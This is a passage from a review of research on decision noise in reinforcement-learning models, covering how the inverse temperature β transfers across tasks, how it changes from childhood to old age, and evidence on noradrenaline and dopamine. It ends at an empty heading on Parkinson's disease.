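The average temperature (1/β), which is higher for noisier choices, was 0.095 in the butterfly task (a β of about 10.5) and 0.33 in the reversal task (a β of about 3.0). Both tasks paid either 1 or 0, so the reward scale doesn't explain the gap. If the learned values of two options differ by 0.4, a person picks the better one 99% of the time with the higher β and 77% with the lower. The gap between the tasks was also larger than the differences between people. If 1/β follows a bell curve, about two thirds of people would have a β between 9.6 and 11.6 in the butterfly task and between 2.1 and 5.6 in the reversal task.

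Eckstein and colleagues point out that the reversal task calls for more exploration because the good box keeps changing. People may therefore adjust their β to the task, as they seem to do between short and long games in the horizon task. But some of the drop in β may come from a difference between the two models. The reversal model updates the unopened box as if it had given the opposite outcome. With both values starting at 0.5 and the group's average learning rate of 0.77, a single win moves them to 0.89 and 0.12. Without the extra update, the second value would stay at 0.5 and the difference would be half as large. Wider differences require a lower β to fit the same choices.

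The next table shows how well a parameter in one task predicted the same parameter in another. Eckstein and colleagues controlled for age because younger people chose more noisily in all three tasks, which alone would make the noise measures correlate. The picture task has no fitted β, so its noise measure is a lapse rate.

| Pair of tasks | Noise | Learning rate after wins |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly and reversal | 0.28 | 0.13 |
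| Butterfly and picture | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Reversal and picture | 0.04 | −0.07 |

These coefficients can be read roughly as correlations, so even the highest one for noise means that a person's noise in one task accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The butterfly task resembles each of the other two more than they resemble each other, so transfer may depend on how similar the tasks are, although three pairs of tasks are too few to establish this. The learning rate after losses could be estimated only in the reversal and picture tasks, and its coefficient between them was slightly negative (−0.12).

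People's ranks shift less when the payoffs change but the task stays the same. In the experiment with stable and volatile payoffs, Lee and colleagues found that the learning rate, learning noise and choice temperature all correlated between the reference condition and the other two conditions.

### A ceiling from simulated people

Correlations between tasks could be weak because each task measures decision noise poorly. To check this, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who used the same parameters in all three tasks, then fitted the same models to their choices. Correlations could exceed 0.5 in these simulations, according to the replies to reviewers published with *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*.

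For noise, the real correlations between the butterfly and reversal tasks and between the reversal and picture tasks were significantly below this ceiling, so fitting errors don't fully explain the weak transfer. The correlation between the butterfly and picture tasks did not differ significantly from the ceiling. Since the age-adjusted link between those two tasks was only 0.19, this more likely reflects a low or uncertain ceiling than near-perfect transfer. Like the simulated ceilings for retest reliability, this ceiling is a best case.

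### Does β isolate one process?

If β measures only one process, noise in one task should predict noise in another, and the other parameters should not predict it. Eckstein and colleagues tested this by using all the parameters from one task together to predict each parameter in another.

Noise in the reversal task predicted noise in the butterfly task with a coefficient of 0.14. But perseveration in the reversal task predicted it better (−0.19), and the learning rate after losses predicted it equally well (0.14). In the picture task, the lapse rate predicted butterfly noise with a coefficient of 0.12, compared with −0.18 for the learning rate after losses and −0.19 for the weight on working memory. People who looked noisy in the butterfly task therefore tended to repeat themselves less in the reversal task and rely less on working memory in the picture task. Noise in the butterfly task did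 not significantly predict noise in either of the other tasks. Simulated people with fixed parameters showed a much cleaner separation.

β was more consistent in the behaviour it reflected within each task. In both the butterfly and the reversal task, people with a high 1/β were less accurate and repeated rewarded choices less often. Repeating a choice after a loss went with less noise in the butterfly task but slightly more in the reversal task. So a similar β in two tasks can still describe different responses to losses.

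### Wins transfer better than losses

Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues (2024), in *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood*, found stronger links in 93 people aged 12 to 42. Participants did a reversal task, the two-stage decision task and a Go/NoGo task, in which they learned whether to press left, press right or do nothing for each of eight cues. The models for the Go/NoGo and reversal tasks used separate sensitivities to positive and negative outcomes instead of β, while the two-stage model had a β for each stage.

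| Measure in the other task | Correlation with Go/NoGo sensitivity to positive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Reversal, sensitivity to positive outcomes | 0.47 |
| Reversal, sensitivity to negative outcomes | −0.30 |
| Two-stage, β at the first stage | 0.43 |
| Two-stage, β at the second stage | 0.52 |

The Go/NoGo learning rate was almost uncorrelated with the learning rates in the other tasks (−0.04 to −0.01). Because the sample was small, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0.29 to 0.62, so the true correlation could be close to the strongest one in Eckstein and colleagues' data. Age probably adds little to the correlation. Go/NoGo sensitivity to positive outcomes correlated with age at 0.24, and if the other measures did too, age alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.06 between them.

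The negative correlations would make sense if sensitivity to losses is not the opposite of noise. Feedback in the Go/NoGo task was misleading 20% of the time. Someone who answers correctly on 90% of trials gets 69% of her negative feedback after correct answers, so if she reacts strongly to it, she will often abandon the right response. Scholz and colleagues found that people with a higher sensitivity to negative outcomes in this task did worse in both this task and the reversal task. They also had a lower β at the second stage of the two-stage task (a correlation of −0.26). A researcher who treats both sensitivities as inverse temperatures could therefore describe the same person as consistent or noisy, depending on which one she reports.

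### Five tasks and a larger sample

In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, 548 people did five online tasks. Two were bandit tasks, one with four doors whose payoffs drifted and the other with safe and risky slot machines. In the other three, people chose whether to do mental work for points, chose gambles with stated amounts, or judged the direction of moving dots when one answer was rewarded more often. Each model had at least one parameter that scaled rewards or value differences, as β does.

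These parameters correlated most strongly between the two bandit tasks, at 0.23 in absolute value. (The reported sign is negative because of how one parameter was coded.) When Pike and colleagues fitted both tasks jointly, the correlation rose to 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.43. Unreliable estimates had therefore lowered the first figure, but even at 0.35 the two parameters share only about 12% of their variance. This is also the best case, because the researchers chose this pair for having the strongest correlation.

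In an exploratory analysis, Pike and colleagues then found four groups of parameters that varied together, one of which resembled inverse temperature. None corresponded to a learning rate, although only two of the tasks had one. But in the data from 115 people who repeated the tasks two weeks later, grouping the parameters by task fitted better than grouping them by what they were supposed to measure. Neither fitted well. A standard index of fit, which researchers usually want to be at least 0.9, was 0.70 for the grouping by task and 0.58 for the other.

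Trade-offs between parameters such as α and β make parameters from one task vary together even if the underlying processes don't. This favours grouping by task, so the comparison is weaker evidence against a common β than it appears.

### When the parameters differ in meaning

Bandit tasks that look alike can give unrelated estimates. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, gave 236 people the horizon task, a two-armed bandit and a restless four-armed bandit. The parameters for the influence of value, which play the role of β, hardly correlated across tasks, and the correlation between the two-armed and restless bandits was −0.17. Unreliable estimates can shrink a positive correlation but can't turn it into a true negative one.

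The models probably contributed to this result. The two-armed bandit model used Gershman's hybrid rule, which includes the difference in value both by itself and divided by total uncertainty. When Witte and colleagues simulated and refitted choices, the two terms' weights correlated at −0.79, so fitting could hardly separate their effects. In the real data, the second term accounted for almost all the influence of value. The horizon task's parameter instead measured how much the influence of value changed between short and long games. After simplifying the models, Witte and colleagues did find a common factor for value-guided choice across the three tasks.

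However, the wider evidence on exploration is not encouraging. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, a registered report comparing several behavioural measures of exploration, found very little evidence that they agree with one another.

### Trait, ability or a poor fit

The best evidence for a lasting trait comes from a larger set of tasks. In *Decision-making ability, psychopathology, and brain connectivity*, Moutoussis, Garzón and colleagues (2021) gave seven tasks to 830 people aged 14 to 24 and extracted 32 measures. They found four factors, but only one, which they named decision acuity, drew on several tasks. People with high acuity chose less noisily when weighing economic risks, gathering information, and doing the Go/NoGo and two-stage tasks. When 571 of the participants returned about 18 months later, their acuity scores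 correlated at 0.68 with their earlier ones, compared with 0.77 for IQ.

So people differ in some lasting way that isn't specific to β. High acuity also went with faster learning, quicker responses and more patience for delayed rewards. Most of what each task measured was also separate from what the others measured. The four factors together explained less than a fifth of the variance in 22 of the 32 measures.

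That mixture looks more like general ability. Acuity correlated at 0.50 with overall winnings, but this is weak evidence because noisy choices lower winnings whatever causes the noise. Working memory is a better test because separate tasks measure it. Witte and colleagues found that their factor for value-guided choice correlated highly with working memory capacity, and they question whether the factor adds information beyond general performance. This ability is broader than IQ, since Moutoussis and colleagues found that acuity predicted winnings independently of IQ.

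Effort is harder to separate from ability. Eckstein and colleagues combined 54 parameters and measures of behaviour from their three tasks and looked for the main differences between people. The largest component, which explained 25% of the variance, grouped noisy choices with missed trials, slow responses and low accuracy. Someone who was tired or bored throughout the session would score badly on all of these and have a low β in every task. Temporary boredom can't explain agreement over 18 months, but a lasting tendency in some people to try less hard in experiments could.

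The shared part of β could also arise because the models fit the same people badly in every task. Suppose everyone has a true β of 5, but half of them also follow a routine that the models leave out, which lowers their fitted β to 2.6 in both tasks. The fitted βs would correlate perfectly, even though value affects everyone's choices equally strongly. Angela Radulescu, who reviewed the paper by Eckstein and colleagues, raised a similar concern about the butterfly task. Participants could have used working memory, but the task's model had no working memory process, so the noise parameter may have absorbed the effects.

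Eckstein and colleagues argued that it was impractical to solve this by fitting one model to all the tasks. A model simple enough for every task would misdescribe at least some of them, while one with all the relevant processes would have parameters that couldn't be estimated from some tasks. For example, measuring working memory capacity requires blocks with different numbers of pictures, but the butterfly task always had four butterflies.

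Ability and poor model fit may be part of the same explanation. A person with a small working memory forgets what she has learned, and a model without the right kind of forgetting fits her choices with a low β. Given the link between β and working memory, this seems the most plausible account of much of the variation in β that is shared across tasks. To show a separate trait, researchers would need to find that βs still correlate across tasks among people with similar working memory and engagement. They could also check whether a more flexible model improves the fit most for people with a low β, as it should if their apparent noise is unmodelled behaviour.

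### What a transferred β can predict

Predicting choices in one task with a β fitted in another can be worse than guessing. In Eckstein and colleagues' study, the average participant had a β of 3 in the reversal task and 10.5 in the butterfly task. When the learned values of two options in the reversal task differ by 0.4, a participant with a β of 3 picks the better one 77% of the time. The butterfly β predicts 99%, so it assigns a probability of only 1 or 2% to the worse option, which she picks 23% of the time. The average likelihood per choice is 0.38, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. A preference learner that calibrates β on one kind of choice and applies it to another risks the same mistake.

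Ranks are safer to transfer but give little information about an individual. Suppose someone's 1/β in the butterfly task is one standard deviation above average. With a correlation of 0.28, her predicted 1/β in the reversal task is 0.28 standard deviations above average, which lowers her predicted β from 3.0 to 2.7. Her chance of picking the better option in the same example falls from 77% to 75%. But the 95% range for her β is about 1.5 to 11, which corresponds to a chance of 65% to 99%.

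Choice noise in one task can help predict general performance in another. Scholz and colleagues found that people who chose less noisily after positive outcomes in the Go/NoGo task were more accurate in the reversal task and planned ahead more in the two-stage task. But choice noise can't predict whether they will also learn faster, since learning rates hardly transferred between tasks.

Combining tasks gives a much better measure of what they share. If noise correlated at 0.28 between every pair of tasks, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a reliability of 0.54 for the average of three tasks and 0.73 for seven. The average would be useful for ranking people, but it would measure whatever the tasks have in common, including working memory and effort. To predict choices in a new task, researchers would still have to estimate β from choices in that task.

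## How does decision noise change from childhood to old age?

Decision noise generally falls from childhood to adulthood, so the fitted β rises. Learning rates rise with age in some tasks and fall in others. Some of children's extra noise is probably exploration, but noise also falls with age in a task where exploring is of little use. There is less evidence on older adults, and it suggests weaker working memory and more repetition at least as much as more random choice.

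### Noise falls, but learning rates disagree

Nussenbaum and Hartley (2019), in *Reinforcement learning across development*, reviewed a decade of studies that fitted learning models to people of different ages, and concluded that people become less exploratory in their choices between childhood and adulthood. Falck, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning*, list four earlier studies in which β rose with age and four that found no difference. None of the eight found a fall, which matters more than the four null results because an imprecise estimate of β can easily hide a real difference between age groups. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of learning under uncertainty, includes two more studies in which β rose, one with 74 people aged 9 to 21 and one with 275 people aged 8 to 30.

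The learning rate fell with age in the smaller of those two studies and rose in the larger. Falck and colleagues list one study that found lower learning rates in children, two that found no difference and two that found higher rates in children. One of the last two, *Distentangling the systems contributing to changes in learning during adolescence* (Master, Eckstein and colleagues, 2019), in fact reports that learning rates rose with age during adolescence.

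Differences between samples can't fully explain the conflict, because it also appears within a single sample. Eckstein and colleagues tested the same 8- to 30-year-olds on three tasks. Noise fell with age in all three, but the learning rate rose in the butterfly and picture tasks and dipped during adolescence in the reversal task. Each task also has its own paper, including the one by Master and colleagues and the study of 275 people, so counting papers overstates the number of independent samples.

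A better explanation is that people approach the best settings for each task as they grow up. In most of these tasks, noisier choices earn less money, so the best β is high, but the best learning rate (α) varies. Falck and colleagues calculated that it was 0.29 in their task, which had 32 trials per picture, and they cite another study in which it was about 0.08 over 120 trials. A child with an α of 0.15 would need to raise it in the first task and lower it in the second. Nussenbaum and Hartley similarly found that people get better with age at weighting recent outcomes. But researchers can test this explanation only if they calculate the best α for each task, because otherwise they could describe any trend as an improvement.

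### The same children two years later

Most of these studies compare different people of different ages. Falck and colleagues tested about 140 children aged 6 and 7 and retested most of them two years later. The children learned which of two options usually went with each picture. Choosing the better option brought good feedback on 87.5% of trials, and feedback came either immediately or after five seconds. The ranges in the table cover the two feedback delays.

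| | First test | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better option | 69–70% | 79–80% |
| Repeated a choice after good feedback | 80–81% | 88% |
| Switched after bad feedback | 47–50% | 42% |
| Learning rate α | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| β | 14.6–14.8 | 16.2–16.5 |
| Response time (seconds) | 2.07–2.10 | 1.67–1.70 |

β rose, but the learning rate accounts for more of the improvement. Suppose good feedback counts as 1 and values start at zero. After one success, a child with the first set of averages repeats the choice 57% of the time, and one with the second set does so 69% of the time. Raising β alone would have brought the figure to only 58%. The division is uncertain, though, because α and β are hardest to separate when learning is this slow.

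Greater caution can't have raised β on its own, because it also slows decisions and these children became faster.

### Does growing up resemble an optimisation algorithm?

Some psychologists compare development to simulated annealing, a search algorithm that at first accepts many changes that make its solution worse, then accepts fewer as its "temperature" falls. *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) tested the comparison with data from 281 people aged 5 to 55.

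Participants saw a grid of 64 tiles and had 25 choices per round. They could open a new tile or return to one they had already opened. Neighbouring tiles had similar average payoffs, so a good tile was a clue to other good tiles nearby. The model that Giron and colleagues fitted has three parts:

- Generalisation: a payoff from one tile changes the estimates for others, with a weight that depends on their distance d through exp(−d²/2ℓ²). If ℓ is 1, the weight is 0.61 for an adjacent tile and 0.14 for one two steps away. A larger ℓ spreads the information further.
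- Directed exploration: the usual uncertainty bonus, with weight φ.
- Random exploration: softmax noise, measured by 1/β.

All three parameters changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off.

| Parameter | Change in childhood | Age when the change levelled off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation, ℓ | Rose | 12.7 (7.7 to 19.8) |
| Directed exploration, φ | Fell | 9.1 (7.4 to 11.4) |
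| Decision noise, 1/β | Fell | 7.7 (6.9 to 8.8) |

Noise fell steeply. If the reported slope is in natural logarithms per year, β rose about fivefold between age 5 and the levelling-off point, although the interval for the slope is consistent with anything from a 2-fold to an 18-fold rise. Giron and colleagues found no credible change in any parameter after the levelling-off points.

To compare people with algorithms, Giron and colleagues simulated the average earnings for a million combinations of the three parameters. They then ran several search algorithms, starting from the values fitted to five- and six-year-olds, to find combinations that earned more. The best performer was a form of hill climbing whose randomness dropped fast at first, and its path was also the most similar to the human one. The two paths separated at around ages 14 to 17. Adults had less generalisation and less directed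 exploration than the algorithm, but none of the algorithms earned reliably more than adults aged 25 to 55. Giron and colleagues suggest that people may avoid the extra mental work of generalising and exploring more when it brings no extra reward.

The match in decision noise is weak evidence that development works like these algorithms. In this task, earnings always fall as noise rises, so any process that improves earnings would reduce noise. Many kinds of growth are also fast at first and slow later. Noise was only one of three things that changed, which is more informative because in a model with only α and β, changes in the other two would have appeared as changes in α or β.

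### When does the fall end?

Other results conflict with the finding that decision noise levels off at about age 8. Scholz and colleagues found that noise fell with age in people aged 12 and over. *Learning under uncertainty changes during adolescence* reports that, among 302 people aged 8 to 30 who did the butterfly task, exploratory choices fell with age and performance improved until the early twenties.

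Differences between the models may explain part of the conflict. Giron and colleagues gave directed exploration its own parameter, while the delta rule with softmax treats it as noise. If older children explore unfamiliar options less, the simpler model will show a later rise in β.

The early age at which decision noise levels off may also depend on how Giron and colleagues combined data from three experiments. Many of the youngest children came from one experiment, in which the average age was 6.35. The estimated end of the fall in noise is therefore close to the age at which the other experiments begin to supply most of the data. Giron and colleagues compared the experiments at overlapping ages and found no differences. But they report only that the Bayes factors were below 0.73, and a value near 0.73 is almost no evidence for or against a difference.

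### Why children look noisier

*Developmental Changes in Learning* points out that a low β can mean either a weak response to value or exploration, in children as in adults. The youngest children in the grid task were not choosing at random. Random clicking opens about 21 different tiles in 25 choices, but five- and six-year-olds opened more than that, and they preferred tiles next to the one they had just tried.

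Yet this exploration was excessive for the task and didn't help them find better tiles. The highest payoff they found was lower than that of older participants, and the average payoff of children under 9 fell towards the end of a round.

Exploration could still be useful outside the task. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* cites studies in which children explored more and learned more about the structure of their environment as a result. Liquin and Gopnik note that adults tend to avoid gambles with unknown odds, while children as young as five do not, which may help children explore. But *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (Harhen, 2026) notes that very little work has directly tested how age differences in exploration affect what people learn about structure.

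*Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* removed participants' reason to explore by also showing them the outcome of the option they had not chosen. Choices still became less noisy between adolescence and early adulthood, so exploration can't account for the whole trend. Learning noise could account for some of the rest.

In a simplified horizon task, which varies how long information remains useful, older children and adults explored more in long games than in short ones, while younger children as a group showed no strong sign of adjusting. Younger children may therefore explore a lot without exploring more when the information will be useful for longer.

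If children's errors came from inattention, such as pressing without looking, they should pick a terrible tile as often as a slightly inferior one, as in the ε-greedy rule. Giron and colleagues fitted that rule as an alternative to softmax, and softmax fitted clearly better in every group aged 7 and over. Most errors at those ages therefore depended on the tiles' values. The comparison was ambiguous among five- and six-year-olds, so inattention remains possible at those ages. Inattention could also take a form that ε-greedy doesn't capture, such as paying less attention to the payoffs.

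Misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain the whole age trend in decision noise. Giron and colleagues checked that every participant knew they could repeat a choice, and found no reliable age differences in improvement over rounds. In the study by Falck and colleagues, 13 children at the first test and 6 at the second were still below 50% correct in their last 20 trials, but excluding them did not change the behavioural results.

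How well young children learn depends heavily on the kind of feedback they get. In *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood*, 298 children aged 3 to 17 and 87 adults had to find by trial and error where to reach in a video game. Children aged 3 to 8 failed when success depended partly on chance and the target was a continuous range. They did much better with separate targets and feedback that followed a fixed rule. A young child may treat a chance failure as a sign that a good choice was wrong and abandon it, which would appear as noise in a standard bandit model.

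The reaching study also complicates the idea that children explore more. In its model, performance improved with age because movement noise (which included sensory and memory noise) decreased and exploration after failures increased. A single β combines variability after failures, which can help the learner find a better option, with variability after successes, which mostly leads the learner away from a good one.

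Finally, the models may describe adults better than children. The grid model predicted older participants' choices more accurately, and predictions for the children whom Falck and colleagues followed improved from 65.3% to 75.7% over the two years. Giron and colleagues acknowledge that young children may use varied strategies that their model leaves out. But a noisier person is harder to predict even with the correct model, so the lower accuracy for young children could reflect either a poor model or noisier choices. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether a neural network improves predictions most for young children.

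Decision noise may affect other measures of development. Scholz and colleagues calculated that decision noise in the Go/NoGo task accounted for up to 37% of the link between age and how well people maintained their accuracy after a reversal in a different task. Noise may therefore contribute to the age difference, but measurements at one point in time can't show that reducing noise would improve performance.

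### Older adults

Older people often do worse on learning tasks, but *Computational neuroscience across the lifespan* warns that summary scores such as the percentage of correct choices can mislead researchers about the cause. The grid study can't show why older people do worse because its oldest participants were 55.

Collins and Frank's picture task, which varies how much people have to remember, separates the causes most clearly. In that task, weaker working memory accounted for most of older adults' decline in learning, and the slow learning process contributed much less. In a standard softmax fit, weaker memory could look like decision noise. Suppose an older participant has a β of 5 but has forgotten enough that the difference in value between two options has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.4. A model without forgetting still uses 0.6, so it estimates β as 3.3.

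There is also some evidence that older people make noisier choices. In a task with both rewards and punishments, they learned less well from punishments, and in the fitted model this was due to noisier decisions. They also tended to settle on second-best solutions, which in the model was due to a greater imbalance between their learning rates for reward and for punishment.

Perseveration could also explain some of the age differences in fitted noise. Bruckner (2020) suggests that children and older adults stick with earlier behaviour because they settle for a good-enough answer when their mental resources are limited. In *Age dependent statistical learning trajectories reveal differences in information weighting*, 40 younger and 40 older adults differed in performance but had similar learning rates, and the younger group changed its behaviour more readily. Repeating earlier choices can raise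 the fitted β, but after a reversal it makes a person look noisier.

Liquin and Gopnik also cite two studies in which exploration declined in older adults. If that were the only change, a plain softmax fit should usually give older people a higher β, since it treats exploratory choices as noise. Forgetting lowers the estimate. Two older people with the same β may therefore differ in how much they explore and forget, and a group average could hide both changes.

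Comparisons between young and old participants also mix up the effects of age and generation. 75-year-olds and 25-year-olds differ in schooling and in experience with computer games, and unfamiliarity with a touchscreen could look like decision noise. Following the same people over time removes the difference between generations but gives participants practice, which also tends to raise β. Giron and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt longitudinal studies of a single task. Researchers could reduce the problem by testing newcomers of the same age at each follow-up. If 70-year-olds who had done the task at 60 had a higher β than 70-year-olds new to it, the difference would probably reflect practice.

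## Do noradrenaline and dopamine control decision noise?

The evidence does not show that either noradrenaline or dopamine consistently controls decision noise. Blocking dopamine lowered β in rats, but mice with unusually high dopamine also had a low β, and the dopamine-raising drug L-dopa left β unchanged in healthy men. In other human studies, a drug that raises noradrenaline and a drug that blocks some of its effects both made choices less random. A change in β is also hard to interpret, because drugs that affect learning or response speed can also change it.

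### What the two theories predict

Noradrenaline and dopamine are neuromodulators, chemicals that small groups of brain cells release over wide areas and that change how strongly other cells respond to their inputs. Most of the brain's noradrenaline comes from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005) proposed that these cells work in two modes. In the phasic mode, they fire at a moderate rate, with bursts when something relevant to the task happens, and the animal exploits what it knows. In the tonic mode, they fire at a steadily higher rate with weaker bursts, and the animal turns to other options. Under this proposal, a lasting fall in a task's returns should bring on the tonic mode.

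On this theory, raising background noradrenaline above a moderate level should lower β. Very low levels cause drowsiness and inattention, which should also make choices noisier, so β should be highest at moderate levels.

Doya (2002) proposed that noradrenaline sets β in the softmax formula. It could do this by changing gain, which is how steeply a cell's firing rises with its input. If two competing groups of cells turn a difference in value into a choice as the two-option softmax does, their gain takes the place of β. So if noradrenaline raises gain, more noradrenaline means less decision noise. The two accounts can therefore predict opposite effects of the same drug.

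The dopamine theory concerns the striatum, the input stage of a set of deep brain structures called the basal ganglia. These structures hold back all actions by constant inhibition and release the one they select. Humphries, Khamassi and Gurney (2012), in *Dopaminergic control of the exploration-exploitation trade-off via the basal ganglia*, modelled two kinds of striatal cell. Dopamine makes cells with D1 receptors more sensitive to their input and cells with D2 receptors less sensitive. For an action with input c, which stands for its learned value, the activities at moderate inputs are

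D1 cells: c(1 + λ) − 0.2

D2 cells: c(1 − λ) − 0.2

where λ is the background level of dopamine, from 0 to 1, and a cell is silent if the result is negative. Take two actions with inputs of 0.5 and 0.3. Without dopamine, the D1 activities are 0.3 and 0.1. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.55 and 0.25, so the gap between the actions grows from 0.2 to 0.3. D1 cells help to release an action, so if they alone decided the choice, β would rise by half. But the gap between the D2 activities shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, so the overall effect depends on the rest of the circuit. In general, the theory predicts that more background dopamine in the striatum raises β and less dopamine lowers it.

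Humphries and colleagues also simulated people learning which symbol in each of three pairs paid out more often. The learning rate was 0.1 at every dopamine level, yet dopamine could appear to affect learning because someone who chooses more consistently gets more practice with the better option.

### Noradrenaline drugs and the locus coeruleus

Reboxetine and atomoxetine raise noradrenaline levels by slowing its removal after release. Jepma and colleagues (2010) gave 52 people either a placebo, a drug that acts on serotonin, or 4 mg of reboxetine. If high background noradrenaline promotes exploration, the reboxetine group should have explored more in a gambling task with drifting payoffs. The groups did not differ in how much they explored. But with about 17 people per group, the study was likely to detect only very large effects, of around one standard deviation.

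Warren and colleagues (2017) gave 22 people atomoxetine in one session and a placebo in another, and measured random and directed exploration separately. Atomoxetine affected only random exploration, as they expected, but reduced it instead of increasing it. This fits the gain account better than the two-mode theory. Atomoxetine also raises dopamine in the frontal lobes, so noradrenaline may not be responsible.

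Dubois and colleagues (2021) tested 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors, and 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors. Their model had a parameter for choices that ignore value entirely, like ε in the ε-greedy rule. Propranolol lowered this parameter, but amisulpride did not. A plain softmax model has no such parameter, so it would probably show the effect of propranolol as a higher β.

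Raising noradrenaline and blocking some of its effects both made people's choices less random. This could happen if choices are least random at an intermediate noradrenaline level, but only if the healthy volunteers in one study started above that level and those in the other started below it. Without a separate measure of people's starting levels, almost any result would fit this theory. The two studies also used different tasks and measured different kinds of randomness, which may be a simpler explanation.

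Experiments on animals can target the locus coeruleus directly. Kane and colleagues (2017) used engineered receptors to raise its background activity in rats that were deciding when to leave a shrinking food source. The rats left earlier, and an increase in decision noise explained this better than a general preference for leaving. This supports the two-mode theory, although the rats also responded more slowly and missed more trials, so they may have been less engaged with the task overall. Tervo and colleagues (2014) had rats compete against a computer that tried to predict their choices. The rats began to choose at random when they could not beat the computer, and input from the locus coeruleus to the anterior cingulate cortex controlled this switch. Noradrenaline can therefore affect the randomness of choices, but a drug that acts on the whole brain may not reproduce the effect of one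 pathway.

Pupil size can serve as an indirect measure of noradrenaline without the use of drugs, because pupils tend to widen when the locus coeruleus is active. Jepma and Nieuwenhuis (2011) found that people's pupils were wider before exploratory choices than before exploitative ones, and Findling and others linked brief widening to noisier learning. But pupils also widen with mental effort and surprise, and other neuromodulators affect them. People tend to explore when payoffs have dropped and they are unsure what to do, so wide pupils may reflect these conditions rather than a signal that makes choices noisier.

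### Opposite results in rats and mice

The clearest support for the dopamine theory comes from *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats* (Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues, 2019). They trained 23 rats to choose between three levers. One lever paid out more often than the others, and which lever was best changed during the task. Before some sessions the rats received flupenthixol, which blocks both D1 and D2 receptors, at doses of up to 0.3 mg/kg.

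The drug lowered β but had no detectable effect on the learning rate or the rate of forgetting. The rats' choices also suggested an effect on β. A lower learning rate should reduce performance mainly at the start of each block, whereas a lower β should reduce it even after the rat has found the best lever. Rats on the drug chose the best lever less often even at the end of a block, and they left it more often after a reward. When Cinotti and colleagues fitted other models, including ε-greedy and softmax with an uncertainty bonus, only the parameter for random exploration changed with the dose.

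They also checked whether the trade-off between α and β could have misled them. When they allowed only α to differ between doses, it differed significantly, so a change in α could mimic at least part of the change in β. But when they simulated rats in which only one of the two parameters changed, they could tell which one by fitting the model with all parameters free. It is therefore unlikely that the change they found in β was really a change in α, at least if the rats learned roughly as the model assumes.

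However, a drug can lower the fitted β without acting at the moment of choice. Cinotti and colleagues proved that in their model, weakening the effect of reward on learning is equivalent to lowering β, as is reducing reward sensitivity. For example, if the drug made rewards count for 70% of their normal amount, a β of 5 would appear as 3.5.

The result would be different if the drug halved positive prediction errors but left the reward unchanged. This is the same as halving the learning rate for positive prediction errors, α₊. For levers that pay out on 80% and 20% of presses, the average learned values would settle near 0.67 and 0.11 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The gap would fall only from 0.60 to 0.56, so β would hardly change, whereas halving the reward would cut the gap to 0.30. Whether a loss of dopamine appears in α or in β can therefore depend on a small difference in how it affects learning.

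Evidence from mice suggests the opposite. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* describes an experiment in which mice lived in cages with two levers and had to earn all their food. One lever always gave a pellet after 20 presses, while the other required more, and the levers swapped roles every 20 to 40 minutes. Some mice had a genetic change that slows the removal of dopamine, which raises its background level. Earlier work had suggested that more dopamine would make reward history affect choices more strongly, and so raise β.

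β was lower in the mice with high dopamine, at about 26 compared with 40 in normal mice, with ten mice in each group. Both values are large because few presses brought a pellet. The learning rates were almost the same, at 0.044 and 0.042. The mice with high dopamine noticed when the levers swapped, but then pressed both about equally.

The two groups behaved alike in a version of the experiment where the lever requiring fewer presses never changed, although a lower β should have made the high-dopamine mice waste presses there too. The learned difference in value may have been so large in this version that β hardly mattered, and with six mice per group a moderate effect would be easy to miss. But the high-dopamine mice may also have had a problem specific to changing conditions, which the model could represent only as a low β.

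Acute drugs and lifelong genetic changes may have different effects because a brain that develops with high dopamine can adapt to it. The rat and mouse results could also differ because an intermediate dopamine level is best, but this explanation has the same problem as it does for noradrenaline. Costa and colleagues found that raising dopamine in monkeys with a drug that blocks its removal had no effect on β. As Cinotti and colleagues point out, the drug instead increased the monkeys' interest in new options.

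### L-dopa and haloperidol in healthy men

*Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* tested dopamine drugs on the four-armed restless bandit. In three sessions a week apart, the same 31 men took 150 mg of L-dopa, 2 mg of haloperidol and a placebo, one per session. The body turns L-dopa into dopamine, while haloperidol blocks dopamine D2 receptors. The researchers expected both random and directed exploration to increase under L-dopa and decrease under haloperidol.

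Neither drug changed β or the tendency to repeat the last choice. L-dopa reduced the uncertainty bonus, φ, and so lowered directed exploration. The share of choices of the most uncertain arm was 2.8 percentage points lower under L-dopa than under placebo. Earnings, switching and response times did not differ significantly between sessions.

The lack of an effect on β is weaker evidence against the dopamine theory than it looks. The theory concerns background dopamine, but brain scans suggest that L-dopa mostly strengthens short bursts of dopamine in the striatum. Low doses of haloperidol can raise dopamine release by blocking D2 receptors that sit on dopamine-releasing cells and limit their output. A 2 mg dose may therefore have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

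The model used a Kalman filter with fixed settings, so it had no free learning rate. If L-dopa changed how quickly the men learned, the change could only have shown up in β, φ or the repetition term.

A particular concern is that the drug analysis accounted only for repetition of the last choice. Tuzsus and colleagues later found in the placebo data that earlier choices also have an influence. If L-dopa strengthened this longer-lasting habit, the men would have chosen uncertain arms less often, which could have lowered the simpler model's estimate of φ. Fitting the model that includes earlier choices to all three sessions would show whether the L-dopa effect remains.

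### Parkinson's disease

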